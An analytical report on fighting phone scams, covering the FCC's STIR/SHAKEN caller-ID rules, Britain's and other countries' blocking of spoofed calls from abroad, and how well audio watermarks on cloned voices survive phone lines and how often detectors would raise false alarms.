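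These objections are strongest in the case of someone who buys a single prepaid phone. One phone can't place five million calls in a week, so checking its owner's ID would do little to stop the campaigns that dominate the FCC's evidence. The FCC has asked whether to reserve the stricter checks for high-volume customers and whether prepaid service should have different rules. Exempting small customers would also have a drawback, because a scammer who calls grandparents one at a time needs only one anonymous phone.

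The April and May proposals still appear to be pending. The FCC received replies to comments on the first in late July 2026 and comments on the second in August. In its latest step, on November 19, it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting US phone numbers directly, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*. Telecompaper adds that internet phone companies will need new national security certifications for direct access, even if they already have it. Rules on direct access do not stop companies from getting numbers through resellers, which most of the FCC's robocall investigations have involved. The checks on upstream providers would take effect at least 12 months after publication, so even if the FCC adopted them in January 2027, phone companies would not have to follow them until 2028.

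## What happened to spoofing in the United States and in countries that chose other methods

The rules now before the FCC would repair STIR/SHAKEN, but some critics think it is beyond repair. *Global STIR/SHAKEN Is Dead; What Comes Next?*, an article on Commsrisk, a website about risks in the phone industry, argues that the system has failed and that countries should stop suspicious calls at their borders instead. Whether the system has failed depends partly on what it was supposed to achieve.

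According to INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups for phone companies, the FCC decided in its first three-yearly review, in 2022, to judge STIR/SHAKEN by how well it authenticates caller ID. A system could pass that test without preventing any scam calls. People who receive calls have more reason to care whether there are fewer spoofed calls, fewer illegal calls of any kind, smaller fraud losses or faster ways to find the culprits.

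The US figures for these outcomes are patchy. The figures on spoofing complaints below come from the FCC's December 2025 annual report to Congress. The other figures come from the FTC and the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, as compiled in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | Best US figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed calls | Spoofing complaints to the FCC: 53,763 in 2020, 29,180 in 2024 | People often can't tell whether a number is spoofed |
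| Illegal calls | Estimated robocalls per month: 2.56 billion in 2025, the most since 2019 | Some robocalls are legal, and many illegal calls aren't robocalls |
| Illegal calls | Do Not Call complaints to the FTC: 2.12 million in 2023, 2.09 million in 2024, over 2.6 million in 2025 | People complain about unwanted calls, illegal or not |
| Money lost | Median reported loss to phone fraud: $1,400 in 2022, $1,835 in 2025 | Many victims never report |
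| Tracing time | No average in the FCC's report | Nothing to compare |

### Fewer complaints but more robocalls

Spoofing complaints to the FCC fell by 46 percent between 2020 and 2024. Until 2023, complaints to the agency about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry fell almost as fast, so the drop in spoofing complaints may not reflect the success of caller attestation.

| Year | Spoofing complaints | Do Not Call complaints | Spoofing complaints per 100 Do Not Call complaints |
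|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 92,043 | 58 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 97,677 | 58 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 70,753 | 56 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 57,917 | 55 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 73,028 | 40 |

STIR/SHAKEN does not stop telemarketers from calling numbers on the Do Not Call registry under their own names and numbers, so something else probably explains most of the drop up to 2023, perhaps better call blocking or people giving up on complaining. The two series diverged only in 2024, when spoofing complaints fell by another 8 percent while Do Not Call complaints rose by 26 percent. This would be consistent with callers switching from spoofed numbers to rented ones, but it is only one year of data, and the FCC can count one complaint in several columns.

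Robocall estimates are less encouraging. The monthly average fell from 2019 to 2020, but signing wasn't yet mandatory, so STIR/SHAKEN can't explain that drop. The average then rose for three years in a row up to 2025. Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a robocall. The same consumer organization counted 4.1 billion in December 2025 alone, probably because that figure includes legal calls such as appointment reminders.

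Reported losses to phone fraud came to $1.1 billion in 2025. The median loss was 31 percent higher than in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. A higher median could mean that scammers have become more persuasive, or only that fewer people report small losses.

Tracing has almost certainly become faster, but signatures may not be the main reason. The FCC reports that investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company on a call's route. The Industry Traceback Group now sends its requests through an online portal, and since January 2024 phone companies have had to answer within 24 hours. Both changes would have sped up tracing even without STIR/SHAKEN. In the procedure the FCC describes, the group still starts with the company that delivered the call and works back one company at a time.

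The group began 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2023. Tracebacks of live calls, most of them apparently spoofed, rose from 607 to 1,408. In 69 percent of completed tracebacks, the originating provider warned the caller or cut off service, down from 84 percent the year before, possibly because live calls are harder cases. The group also identified 275 phone companies that had not come up before, compared with 270 in 2023, so there is no sign that the supply of new companies willing to carry such calls is shrinking.

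### Why nobody has a count of spoofed calls

There is no count of spoofed calls, because usually only the originating provider can tell whether a call is spoofed, and a provider that works for scammers won't report it. STIR/SHAKEN could have made a count possible if every call had arrived with an accurate statement about the caller's right to the number, but almost half of calls still arrive unsigned and many A-level attestations are false. The FBI received about 191,000 complaints of "phishing and spoofing" in 2025, but that category also covers email and text messages.

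Other changes since 2021 could make STIR/SHAKEN look more effective than it was. When call analytics block a spoofed call, nobody complains about it, so better blocking lowers the number of complaints even if scammers spoof as much as ever. FCC enforcement can shut out a company that carried millions of calls. Scammers can also move to other channels. In the FTC's 2025 data, phone calls were the third most common way for fraudsters to make contact, after text messages and email.

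If signing made spoofing harder and scammers responded by renting numbers, spoofing would have fallen while illegal calls and losses stayed high. Anyone looking only at losses would then miss the fall in spoofing, which would be signing's only achievement.

Comparing phone companies would be more informative than looking at national totals. Large companies had to start signing calls as much as two years before small ones, so an analyst with call records could check whether calls with obviously invalid numbers fell first among the large companies' customers.

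### What defenders and critics point to

The FCC's second three-yearly review had a broader subject than the first. *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Two Periodic TRACED Act Obligations* (FCC, 2025) asked how well the system works "as a tool to combat illegal robocalls". The FCC's May 2026 proposal cites the resulting 2025 report in stating that call signing supports tracebacks and gives call analytics useful information (FCC, 2026). Both benefits are plausible, because an A attestation roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, and a signature identifies a company that investigators can question. But these benefits go to phone companies and investigators, and both could exist even if spoofing had not become rarer.

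Defenders also point to the largest carriers, which now authenticate most calls, according to The Record's *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules*. Spoofing between large carriers is plausibly uncommon, since each can look up the numbers it assigned to its own customers. The much lower rate at which certain large carriers give A-level attestations to invalid numbers is consistent with this. Still, the share of signed calls only measures how many companies take part, so it doesn't show how many callers spoof their numbers.

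Many in the industry think that STIR/SHAKEN has not had a fair trial. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarizes what companies and trade groups told the FCC for the second review. Eight said non-IP links undermine the system, and five complained about improper A-level attestations. In an earlier article, *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*, TransNexus argued that the system can reach its full potential if the phone company that knows the caller signs the call and the signature arrives intact. That may be true, but after more than five years it is fair to count the difficulty of meeting those conditions against the system.

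Critics mainly object that information alone doesn't stop a call. The National Consumer Law Center cites SK Teleco, whose calls other companies kept carrying despite repeated tracebacks. Commsrisk argues more generally that somebody has to decide to block a call, shut down a company or arrest a caller, and that the system's advocates never explained how signatures would lead to those decisions. It also says that signing is far too expensive and that advocates refuse to estimate the cost, but it gives no estimate of its own.

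STIR/SHAKEN needs no foreign cooperation for a domestic call, such as one from Tampa to Ocala. Foreign participation matters for calls that enter from abroad, where a gateway provider usually can't check the number. Commsrisk therefore goes too far when it argues that STIR/SHAKEN cannot work unless every country uses it.

Altwlkany and colleagues also judge the system ineffective. They cite researchers at North Carolina State University who analyzed about three million calls and found that robocallers had adapted to STIR/SHAKEN. The researchers also found that robocalls were declining at the time, but that trend later reversed. The critics are right that STIR/SHAKEN has not reduced robocalls or phone fraud enough to show up in national figures. Their case is weaker on spoofing itself, which may well have fallen.

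### A count of robocalls across countries

If signing had little effect, countries that chose other methods might have done better. The broadest recent comparison is a June 2026 study by Altwlkany and colleagues. Their employer, the communications company Infobip, gave them phone numbers to use as a honeypot. Nobody advertised the numbers or made calls from them, so almost any call to them was unsolicited. On an average day the honeypot had about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 in other countries.

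It ran from June 2025 to February 2026, with a long break in the summer and a short one in November. In some periods it rejected every call and logged the two phone numbers and the time. In others it answered, warned callers that it would record them, and recorded those who stayed on the line. To remove likely misdials, the researchers dropped caller numbers that appeared only once. That left 8.7 million rejected calls, 95 percent of them to US numbers. There were about 693 calls for each available US number and 4.25 for each number elsewhere, a ratio of roughly 163 to 1.

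The direction of this result is probably right, but the size is uncertain. The calls reached 240,163 different US numbers, about 20 times as many as the honeypot had on an average day, so its US numbers apparently changed often. The researchers don't explain this turnover. Some of the numbers might have recently belonged to businesses or people and still received calls meant for them. Among numbers that received at least one call, those outside the United States averaged 44.8 calls, compared with 34.6 for US numbers. The researchers attribute this to callers concentrating on a small share of the foreign numbers.

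The study cannot show whether signing works better than blocking, because it combines all non-US phone numbers, including those in Canada, where phone companies must sign calls, and Britain, where they block certain foreign calls instead. It reports 217,787 calls to Britain and 33,373 to Canada, but not how many numbers it used in each country, so readers cannot calculate the calls per number for either. It also covers a single period, and Americans may have received far more robocalls than other people long before 2021.

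The study does not measure spoofing either. In about 90 percent of calls, the displayed number came from the same country as the number dialed, which the researchers call strong evidence of spoofing. But an honest local business or a scammer with a rented local number would produce the same match. About a third of the US calls with enough speech to analyze gave a number to call back, so those callers had less need to fake the displayed number.

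### Britain's choice to block foreign calls

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, considered a signing system in 2023. Its plan was stricter than the American one because terminating providers would have refused most calls without an attestation. Britain also expected to retire the vast majority of its old networks by the end of 2025, which would have avoided much of the trouble that non-IP links cause for signatures in the US.

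Ofcom still decided against signing in February 2024. Its *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) gives several reasons. Foreign phone companies would have no duty to sign, so most calls from abroad would get only the equivalent of a C. Signing alone could not distinguish a British traveler phoning home from a scammer abroad who displayed a British mobile number. Signing would also be slow and expensive to introduce. Consumer groups mostly favored the plan, while phone companies, which would have had to pay for it, doubted that it would work. Ofcom said it might reconsider if other measures failed.

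The alternative is to block calls from abroad that display a British landline number. Few callers outside Britain have a good reason to display one, so the company that brings the call into the country can block it without knowing who is calling. Each call carries a network number, which phone companies use to identify where it came from, and a presentation number, which appears on the screen. At first, British companies mainly checked the network number. Since January 2025, Ofcom's guidance has also covered landline presentation numbers, with exceptions for uses such as some overseas call centers.

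Phone companies reported that blocking had large effects. TalkTalk told Ofcom that calls to its customer contact centers fell by about 60 percent after it started blocking. BT blocked up to a million calls a day in the first month of a similar measure. Both companies preferred blocking to signing, so they had reason to choose favorable figures, but BT's figure is too large to dismiss.

Scammers then seem to have moved to mobile numbers, which Ofcom had exempted to protect travelers' calls. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) reports that about six times as many calls arrived from abroad showing British mobile numbers as mobile companies knew to be genuine. The ratio ranged from four to thirteen between companies. Some of the extra calls were legitimate, such as those from internet services that rent out mobile numbers, but Ofcom still thinks criminals probably make tens or even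 hundreds of millions of calls a year with spoofed British mobile numbers.

From July 2027, British phone companies will have to hide the mobile number on any call from abroad that they cannot verify. They can verify calls that travelers make over 4G or 5G, because these normally pass through the caller's home network, but many calls over older networks don't. Unverified calls will still go through with the number withheld. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24 percent of phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number, compared with 17 percent for a withheld number, so many people will still pick up. The larger benefit may be to families, because a scammer calling from abroad could no longer make a daughter's mobile number, and with it her name, appear on her mother's phone.

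Commsrisk's *Why Countries Like the UK Need to Use ‘Is Roaming’ Checks* argues that other regulators have gone further in less time. Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia, for example, have phone companies check whether the owner of a mobile number is actually abroad. Ofcom responds that Britain has no comparable system and that building one would be difficult.

Several British measures have improved:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
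|---|---|---|
| Mobile users who got a suspicious call | 45% in 2021, 39% in 2024 | 32% in February 2026 |
| All phone users who got a suspicious call | 42% in February 2025 | 37% in February 2026 |
| Losses when fraud that began by phone or text led the victim to make a bank transfer | About £213 million in 2022 | About £160 million in 2025 |

The Independent's *Millions of calls from abroad to be blocked under new crackdown* gives the earlier mobile figures, and ISPreview's *Ofcom UK to Restrict Number Spoofing to Tackle Scam Calls from Abroad* (2025) gives the earlier figure for all phone users. The loss figures come from UK Finance data in Ofcom's 2024 decision and 2026 statement. Losses from fraud that began by phone or text fell by about a quarter, while total losses to this type of fraud rose by 19 percent.

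This is a better record than the American one, but blocking may explain only part of it. The share of mobile users who got suspicious texts also fell, from 74 percent in 2021 to 56 percent in 2024, and blocking foreign calls could not have caused that directly. Banks may have become better at stopping suspicious transfers. The surveys cover any suspicious call, including those from scammers inside Britain who use real numbers.

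### Other countries that signed or blocked

Canada began requiring STIR/SHAKEN on November 30, 2021, five months after the main US deadline. NANC's *Adoption of Caller ID Authentication Technology and Other Techniques to Combat Robocalls*, written for the FCC by an advisory council on phone numbers, describes Canada's rules but gives no results, and the honeypot study gives no Canadian rate. Canadian data ought to provide the best test of signing, since a fall in spoofing there but not in the United States might point to faults in the American rollout.

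France is a poor test for a different reason. A 2020 law gave phone companies three years to authenticate numbers, and an industry group chose STIR/SHAKEN because it was already available and would work between companies. When the deadline passed in 2023, media reports cited by Ofcom indicated that the authorities would not yet enforce the rule, so any lack of improvement in that period would show little about whether signing reduces spoofing.

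More countries have chosen to block calls from abroad that show domestic numbers, or to hide those numbers. Since December 2021, Germany has required phone companies to hide German landline numbers on calls from abroad. In November 2023, a European telecom committee recommended that its 46 member countries either block such calls or hide their numbers, according to Commsrisk. Italian companies have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day since November 2025 because the calls came from abroad with Italian numbers. That figure does not show how many scam calls still arrive, because an automated dialer can try the same person repeatedly and a scammer can switch to a number that the filter lets through.

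### Border checks in the United States

The British approach of checking calls at the border would catch fewer calls in the United States. NANC reports that almost 56 percent of the suspected illegal robocalls that the Industry Traceback Group traced between October 2021 and February 2022 came from callers abroad, but almost 60 percent of the tracebacks led to an originating provider based in the United States. A scammer abroad can connect over the internet to a US phone company, which places the call as a domestic one, so a border check would miss it.

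If those figures are typical, a border check could have caught at most about 40 percent of the traced calls. The figures are several years old, cover only calls that displayed US numbers, and reflect the group's choice of which calls to trace. Even so, stopping a large part of that 40 percent would be worthwhile. Some scammers would probably switch to US phone companies, much as British scammers seem to have moved to mobile numbers.

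The numbering system is another obstacle. British mobile numbers have their own prefix, so phone companies could start by blocking calls from abroad that showed British landline numbers, without affecting travelers using their mobiles. US mobile and landline numbers look the same, and Canada and several Caribbean countries share the +1 country code. A gateway provider would therefore need some way to recognize American travelers from the start.

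US businesses also use foreign call centers that display American numbers. Commsrisk claims that protecting those calls is the real reason the United States prefers signing. It offers no direct evidence of that motive, but a strict border block would stop calls from a bank's overseas support staff as well as from people impersonating them. Signing could help if the call center could prove its right to the number, for example with a delegate certificate. The gateway provider could then let the call through, and block calls without such proof or hide their numbers.

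## Watermarks in synthetic speech sent over a phone line

Call signatures and border checks apply to the displayed number, so they can't show whether the voice is synthetic. A watermark might, and because it is part of the sound, it could also cross the old links that drop call signatures. Suppose a scammer clones a daughter's voice with a service that runs on its maker's servers and watermarks everything it generates. A detector could then identify the clone during the call, as long as the watermark survives the phone line and the detector rarely flags ordinary speech.

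### How a service marks a voice

Most recent audio watermarks use two neural networks trained together. The embedder makes a small change to the speech, and the detector looks for that change. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez et al., 2024) introduced AudioSeal, an early example that researchers still use as a benchmark.

AudioSeal treats a second of speech as 16,000 numbers, called samples. The embedder computes the mark, a much quieter signal *δ*, from the original speech *s*, and the service sends out the sum, *s* + *δ*. The detector gives each sample a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the sample is to contain the mark.

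During training, the developers mark one-second clips and then damage the audio with filters, noise, echo or compression. The detector has to tell the damaged marked speech from unmarked speech. The training program keeps adjusting both networks to reduce a total error, which in simplified form is

*L* = *a* × (audible change) + *b* × (detection mistakes) + *c* × (message mistakes).

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part counts, and the last part applies only if the mark carries a message. The first two parts conflict because a stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to hear. AudioSeal eases the conflict by using auditory masking, in which a louder sound keeps people from noticing a faint one at the same moment and in the same frequency range. Its training penalizes a mark that is loud compared with the speech around it, so the embedder learns to produce marks that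 the speech masks.

San Roman and colleagues decide whether a clip contains the mark by averaging the detector's scores and comparing the result with a threshold, normally 0.5. A lower threshold detects more marked speech but also causes more false alarms. Averaging is a problem for calls like Sharon Brightwell's, in which the supposed daughter spoke only briefly. If a clone spoke for three seconds of a 30-second clip, even perfect scores would average only about 0.1. A detector for phone calls would therefore have to judge short stretches separately. AudioSeal can do this, and when only one second of a ten-second clip had the mark, the stretch it identified matched the marked one almost exactly.

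*CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) shows how hard it is to make a watermark both durable and inaudible. It changed an older watermark in four steps. For each step, the table gives the speech quality, using a computed rating called PESQ on which higher is better, and the lowest F1 detection score across 22 kinds of damage. F1 combines the share of marked clips the detector found with the share of its alerts that were right, and a perfect detector gets 1.

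| Version | Speech quality | Lowest detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Older watermark | 4.02 | 0.03 |
| Train on harsher damage | 3.06 | 0.82 |
| Let the detector focus on the most useful moments | 3.58 | 0.93 |
| Remove the mark where it hurts quality most | 4.09 | 0.68 |
| Add spare bits to repair errors | 4.01 | 0.84 |

Training on more heavily damaged audio made the watermark far more durable but noticeably reduced speech quality. The later steps restored the quality and kept most of the durability. The detection scores come from only 200 clips, so small differences between them mean little.

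Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, measured the same trade-off in a different watermark design. They trained the watermark increasingly heavily on EnCodec, a neural codec (a learned compressor that rebuilds audio from a compact code). The share of the watermark's bits that survived EnCodec rose from 78.8 to 97.1 percent, while the audio's score on PESQ, a measure of speech quality, fell from 3.73 to 3.43.

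### Marks that carry a message

A zero-bit mark shows only that a participating generator made the speech. A multi-bit mark also carries a short message, such as a code for the service or the customer's account.

AudioSeal's optional message has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different codes. That is enough to identify a service, but not to give every customer of a large service a separate code. In tests by San Roman and colleagues on audio damaged in various ways, AudioSeal identified the correct source out of 10,000 possible sources 56.4 percent of the time on average.

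A service can also insert the message while it generates the speech. *MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) does this for generators that build audio from a sequence of discrete codes. It steers the generator toward certain groups of codes, and the pattern of groups encodes a 12-bit message. On unmodified audio, the decoder recovered 97.3 percent of the bits. If errors were independent, all 12 bits would be right only about 72 percent of the time (0.973 to the 12th power). Errors probably cluster in bad clips, so the real share may be higher, but a few wrong bits could still identify the wrong customer.

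A detector can usually still find a damaged watermark even when it can't recover the full message the mark carries. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, sent 2,000 marked clips through EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second (kbps). Their detector found the mark in 92.5 percent of the clips but recovered the whole 16-bit message in only 37 percent. AudioSeal's detector found the mark in 60.5 percent and recovered almost no complete messages. A damaged mark might therefore be enough to warn the person on the phone but not to identify the scammer's account.

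People can't protect themselves from voice cloning simply by watermarking their own recordings. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested marked recordings on three cloning systems that need only a few seconds of speech. With AudioSeal and two other established watermarks, the decoder recovered about half the bits from the cloned speech, no better than guessing. The paper's own watermark kept over 95 percent of the bits, but for most watermarks the cloning service has to add the mark.

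### From the server to the receiver

A traditional phone call uses 8,000 samples per second and can't carry sound above 4,000 hertz, so most of a watermark at higher frequencies would be lost. The standard watermark in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) uses frequencies between about 2,150 and 7,320 hertz, a band that holds only 4.5 percent of the sound energy in a set of recorded phone calls. A version for phone audio uses about 345 to 3,620 hertz, which holds 94.4 percent. The detector verified that version in all 72 phone clips under each of eight test conditions.

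However, that test added the watermark to existing recordings of calls. A voice service would have to add it before the call, often without knowing that the customer planned to play the audio over a phone. The service could use the phone version of the watermark for all its audio, but that version slightly reduces sound quality.

Other watermarks cope better with the narrow band. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, compared AudioSeal, another established system called WavMark, and a new zero-bit watermark designed to survive neural codecs. The test used 1,000 clips of read English speech from a collection called LibriTTS-R, with thresholds that allowed 1 percent false alarms. Four of the tests resemble parts of a phone call:

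| Change to the audio | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing above 4,000 hertz | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Opus compression at 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |

The codec matters as much as the bandwidth. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several codecs used for internet calls, though its watermark marks a live human caller rather than synthetic speech. The detector found 98 percent of marked clips after G.711, a light form of compression long used on phone networks, and 97 percent after Opus at 96 kbps. After Opus at 48 kbps, it found only 8 percent of marked clips and wrongly flagged 50 percent of unmarked ones, up from an already high 19 percent before any compression. The watermark's design is probably at fault rather than Opus, since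 AudioSeal survived Opus at a lower bitrate in all of Juvela's clips.

Neither study includes AMR or EVS, the codec families that mobile networks commonly use, so their results don't show whether a watermark would survive an ordinary call to a mobile phone.

In *CallShield*, Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested a watermark under conditions closer to those of a traditional phone line. They designed it for live human speech at 8,000 samples per second because they consider AudioSeal and similar systems unsuitable for live calls. Their decoder recovered 98 percent of the bits from clean speech and more than 90 percent under simulated phone distortions. Even on clean speech, only 67 percent of complete messages arrived without an error, so the system needs error correction and repeated transmissions.

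**Packet loss.** Internet calls send speech in small packets, some of which never arrive. In the closest test, by Brulec and colleagues, AudioSeal's detector still found every marked clip after dropout was applied to a fifth of the audio. This is encouraging, but a bad connection differs from that test because a lost packet removes a continuous stretch of speech, and the receiving phone may fill the gap with estimated audio that has no watermark.

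Detection results depend heavily on the type and loudness of the noise. AudioSeal's detector found almost every watermarked clip in Juvela's noise test but only 52 percent when Brulec and colleagues added steady white noise. The detector for their own watermark found 99.7 percent, but its false alarm rate rose to 15.1 percent. It used the same threshold in every condition, as a detector on a real phone might have to, because a call's noise level can't be known in advance.

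Phones and calling apps often try to remove noise, which can also damage a watermark. Chernin and Fetaya ran noisy speech through two denoising programs. The older watermark they started from scored 0.07 to 0.37 on detection, and their finished version scored 0.91 to 0.99.

A scammer who plays a cloned voice from a laptop into a handset adds a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone to the audio's route. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine watermarks by playing marked audio from a laptop and recording it again. At half a meter, all but two fell to roughly the level of guessing. At 2.5 and 5 meters, most decoders recovered fewer than 60 percent of the bits, where guessing would get 50. The test used only five samples per watermark, and a laptop microphone rather than a phone's. Software that sends the cloned voice straight into an internet call would avoid this loss.

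High scores on separate tests don't guarantee that a mark will survive a whole call, because damage accumulates. In the study by Brulec and colleagues, AudioSeal's detector found every clip after one pass through EnCodec at its highest tested rate, 88.4 percent after two, 39.3 percent after three and 11.2 percent after four. The most useful missing test is one in which marked speech from several voice services is sent through real landline and mobile calls, including calls that cross more than one phone company's network.

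### What neural codecs leave of a mark

Phone networks mostly use conventional codecs, but many speech generators contain neural codecs, and cloned speech may pass through another neural codec before it reaches the phone. Neural codecs are especially likely to damage watermarks. They keep what they need to rebuild speech that sounds the same and discard much of the rest, which can include the watermark because developers design it to be inaudible.

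Juvela's study shows how widely the results vary:

| Neural codec | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 99.2% | 2.5% | 97.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kbps | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| SNAC, 1.0 kbps | 1.0% | 1.1% | 80.0% |

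With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, guessing would find about 1 percent of marked clips, so AudioSeal and WavMark did little or no better than guessing on the last four codecs. Juvela's version did much better, but its training included Mimi and SNAC, so the other rows are a fairer test of how it would handle an unfamiliar codec.

Other 2026 studies found similar gaps. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) tested watermarks on 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, using a detection score on which guessing gets 0.5. After the clips passed through the EnCodec codec at 6 kbps, AudioSeal scored 0.68 and the better of the paper's two watermark versions scored 0.95. After another codec, WavTokenizer, both of the paper's versions fell to about 0.5, and the best of the five older systems scored 0.62.

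*CochlearMark* (2026) reports results for 6,964 clips of speech, guitar music and other sounds. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, its detection rate fell from 87 percent after EnCodec at 24 kbps to 20 percent at 6 kbps. Marks that a service inserts during generation may last longer. In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), the detection rate stayed above 50 percent in 12 of 14 combinations of generator and codec, even after eight passes through a low-rate codec that the watermark was not designed to withstand.

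The newest watermarks are clearly better at surviving neural codecs, but that improvement can make them perform worse under other conditions. Juvela's version did worse than AudioSeal on all four tests that resemble a phone call. A service that wants its watermark to work in phone scams would need to train it specifically for phone lines. The usual test recordings of people reading aloud are a poor substitute for someone sobbing into a mobile phone.

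### Why most alerts would be false

Scam calls with cloned voices are rare, so even a good detector would mostly flag innocent calls. Let *p* be the share of calls that are scams with marked speech, *d* the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* the false-alarm rate on all other calls. The share of alerts that are scams is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose one call in 10,000 is such a scam, the detector finds 90 percent of them, and its false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent. Out of a million calls, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 scams and about 1,000 of the other 999,900 calls. Only about 8 percent of its alerts would be for scams.

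These numbers are illustrative, but they show which improvements matter. A detector that found every scam would raise the share only to about 9 percent. Fewer false alarms would help far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per million calls | Share of alerts that are scams |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 90% |

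Several of the studies above set their detectors to allow 1 percent false alarms, the highest rate in the table. The lowest rate is about one false alarm per 100,000 unmarked clips, which tests with a few thousand clips can't reliably measure.

Rates per clip also understate how often false alarms would occur over a whole call. A detector that checked a three-minute call every ten seconds would make 18 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 1.8 percent of calls without a watermark would trigger at least one. The detector could require several positive checks in a row, but then it might miss a cloned voice that speaks for only a few seconds.

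The calculation also assumes that every scammer uses a service that adds a detectable mark. Some will speak in their own voices, and others will run voice models on their own computers.

### Lawful callers with synthetic voices

Businesses can use AI agents to confirm appointments or answer customers, and people who can't speak may call with a synthetic voice. If their services watermark the audio, even a perfect detector will flag these calls too.

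Suppose that one call in 100 comes from a lawful AI agent with marked speech, while one in 10,000 is still a scam that uses a marked voice clone. A million calls would then include 10,000 lawful marked calls and 100 marked scams, so only about 1 percent of marked calls would be scams. A better detector could reduce false alarms but wouldn't solve this problem, because the marked voices are all synthetic.

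The mark would still be useful evidence. With 90 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms, an alert would raise the chance of a scam from one in 10,000 to about one in 110. By comparison, an A-level attestation only halves the odds that a call is a robocall. But if just a tenth of the scammers used a watermarking service, an alert would raise the chance of a scam only to about one in 1,100.

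Whether a synthetic voice is alarming also depends on who the caller claims to be. It is normal on a call about a dental appointment, but alarming when the caller claims to be the listener's daughter and says she has just crashed her car. A phone could display "synthetic voice" instead of "likely scam" and leave the judgment to the listener, who knows whether the daughter uses a speech device. Automatic blocking would be much harder to justify, because it would stop about 100 lawful calls for every scam.

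### Who would run the detector

**The handset** is the most private place to run a detector, because the audio never has to leave the phone. Phones probably have enough processing power. *CochlearMark* uses a 145-kilobyte model that runs faster than real time on an ordinary processor. Hao and colleagues timed their detector on nine phones, and it needed between 1 and 22 milliseconds to process each 200 milliseconds of speech.

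A watermark detector installed on millions of phones would be hard to keep secret. San Roman and colleagues advise keeping the detector's parameters confidential, because someone who has them can defeat the watermark much more easily. Handsets would also need to recognize the marks of many voice services. Ten separate detectors, each with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, would together flag about 1 percent of ordinary calls if their errors were independent. A shared watermark standard would remove the need for separate detectors, but leaked parameters would then affect every service at once. Either approach would leave basic landline phones unprotected.

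The carrier could keep the watermark detector on its own servers and protect every phone on its network, including landlines. It could also notice when the same account code appears in thousands of calls. But it would have to analyze the sound of private conversations, nearly all of them innocent. The detector needs no transcript, and the carrier could delete the audio within seconds, but customers would have to trust it not to do more. The carrier could not check calls with end-to-end encryption.

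The bank would have a smaller task. It could check calls to its own staff, tell callers that it was doing so, keep the detector secret, and limit the checks to risky requests. If one in 100 callers who asked for a large transfer to a new account were a scammer using a marked voice clone, about 90 percent of alerts from the detector with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would be correct. This would help against criminals who impersonate customers, but it wouldn't have helped Brightwell, whose bank was not on the call.

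As a compromise for family calls, phones could let people request a check, which would send a few seconds of a suspicious call to a server that kept the detector secret. This would expose less audio than constant monitoring, and the calls checked would include a higher share of scams than calls overall. But a parent who believes the voice would have no reason to request a check.

A watermark can itself threaten privacy. San Roman and colleagues warn that governments could use watermarks to monitor dissidents and companies could use them to identify whistleblowers. If the mark contained an account code, someone who depends on a synthetic voice would reveal that code on every call to anyone with a suitable detector. A zero-bit mark avoids this, but investigators could not use it to link a call to a scammer's account.

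### When a watermark misleads a deepfake detector

A phone company or bank might combine a watermark detector with a deepfake detector, which looks for signs of synthesis in the sound itself and so can catch unmarked clones. But *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) found that watermarks can undermine deepfake detectors. If the synthetic speech in the training data has a watermark and the human speech doesn't, the detector can learn to recognize the watermark instead of the signs of synthesis.

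One experiment compared two otherwise identical detectors, one trained with a watermark on all its fake clips and one trained without it. The first detector called 58 percent of real human recordings fake when the same watermark was added to them, compared with 0.3 percent for the second. The first also missed 80 percent of unmarked fakes, while the second missed 37 percent.

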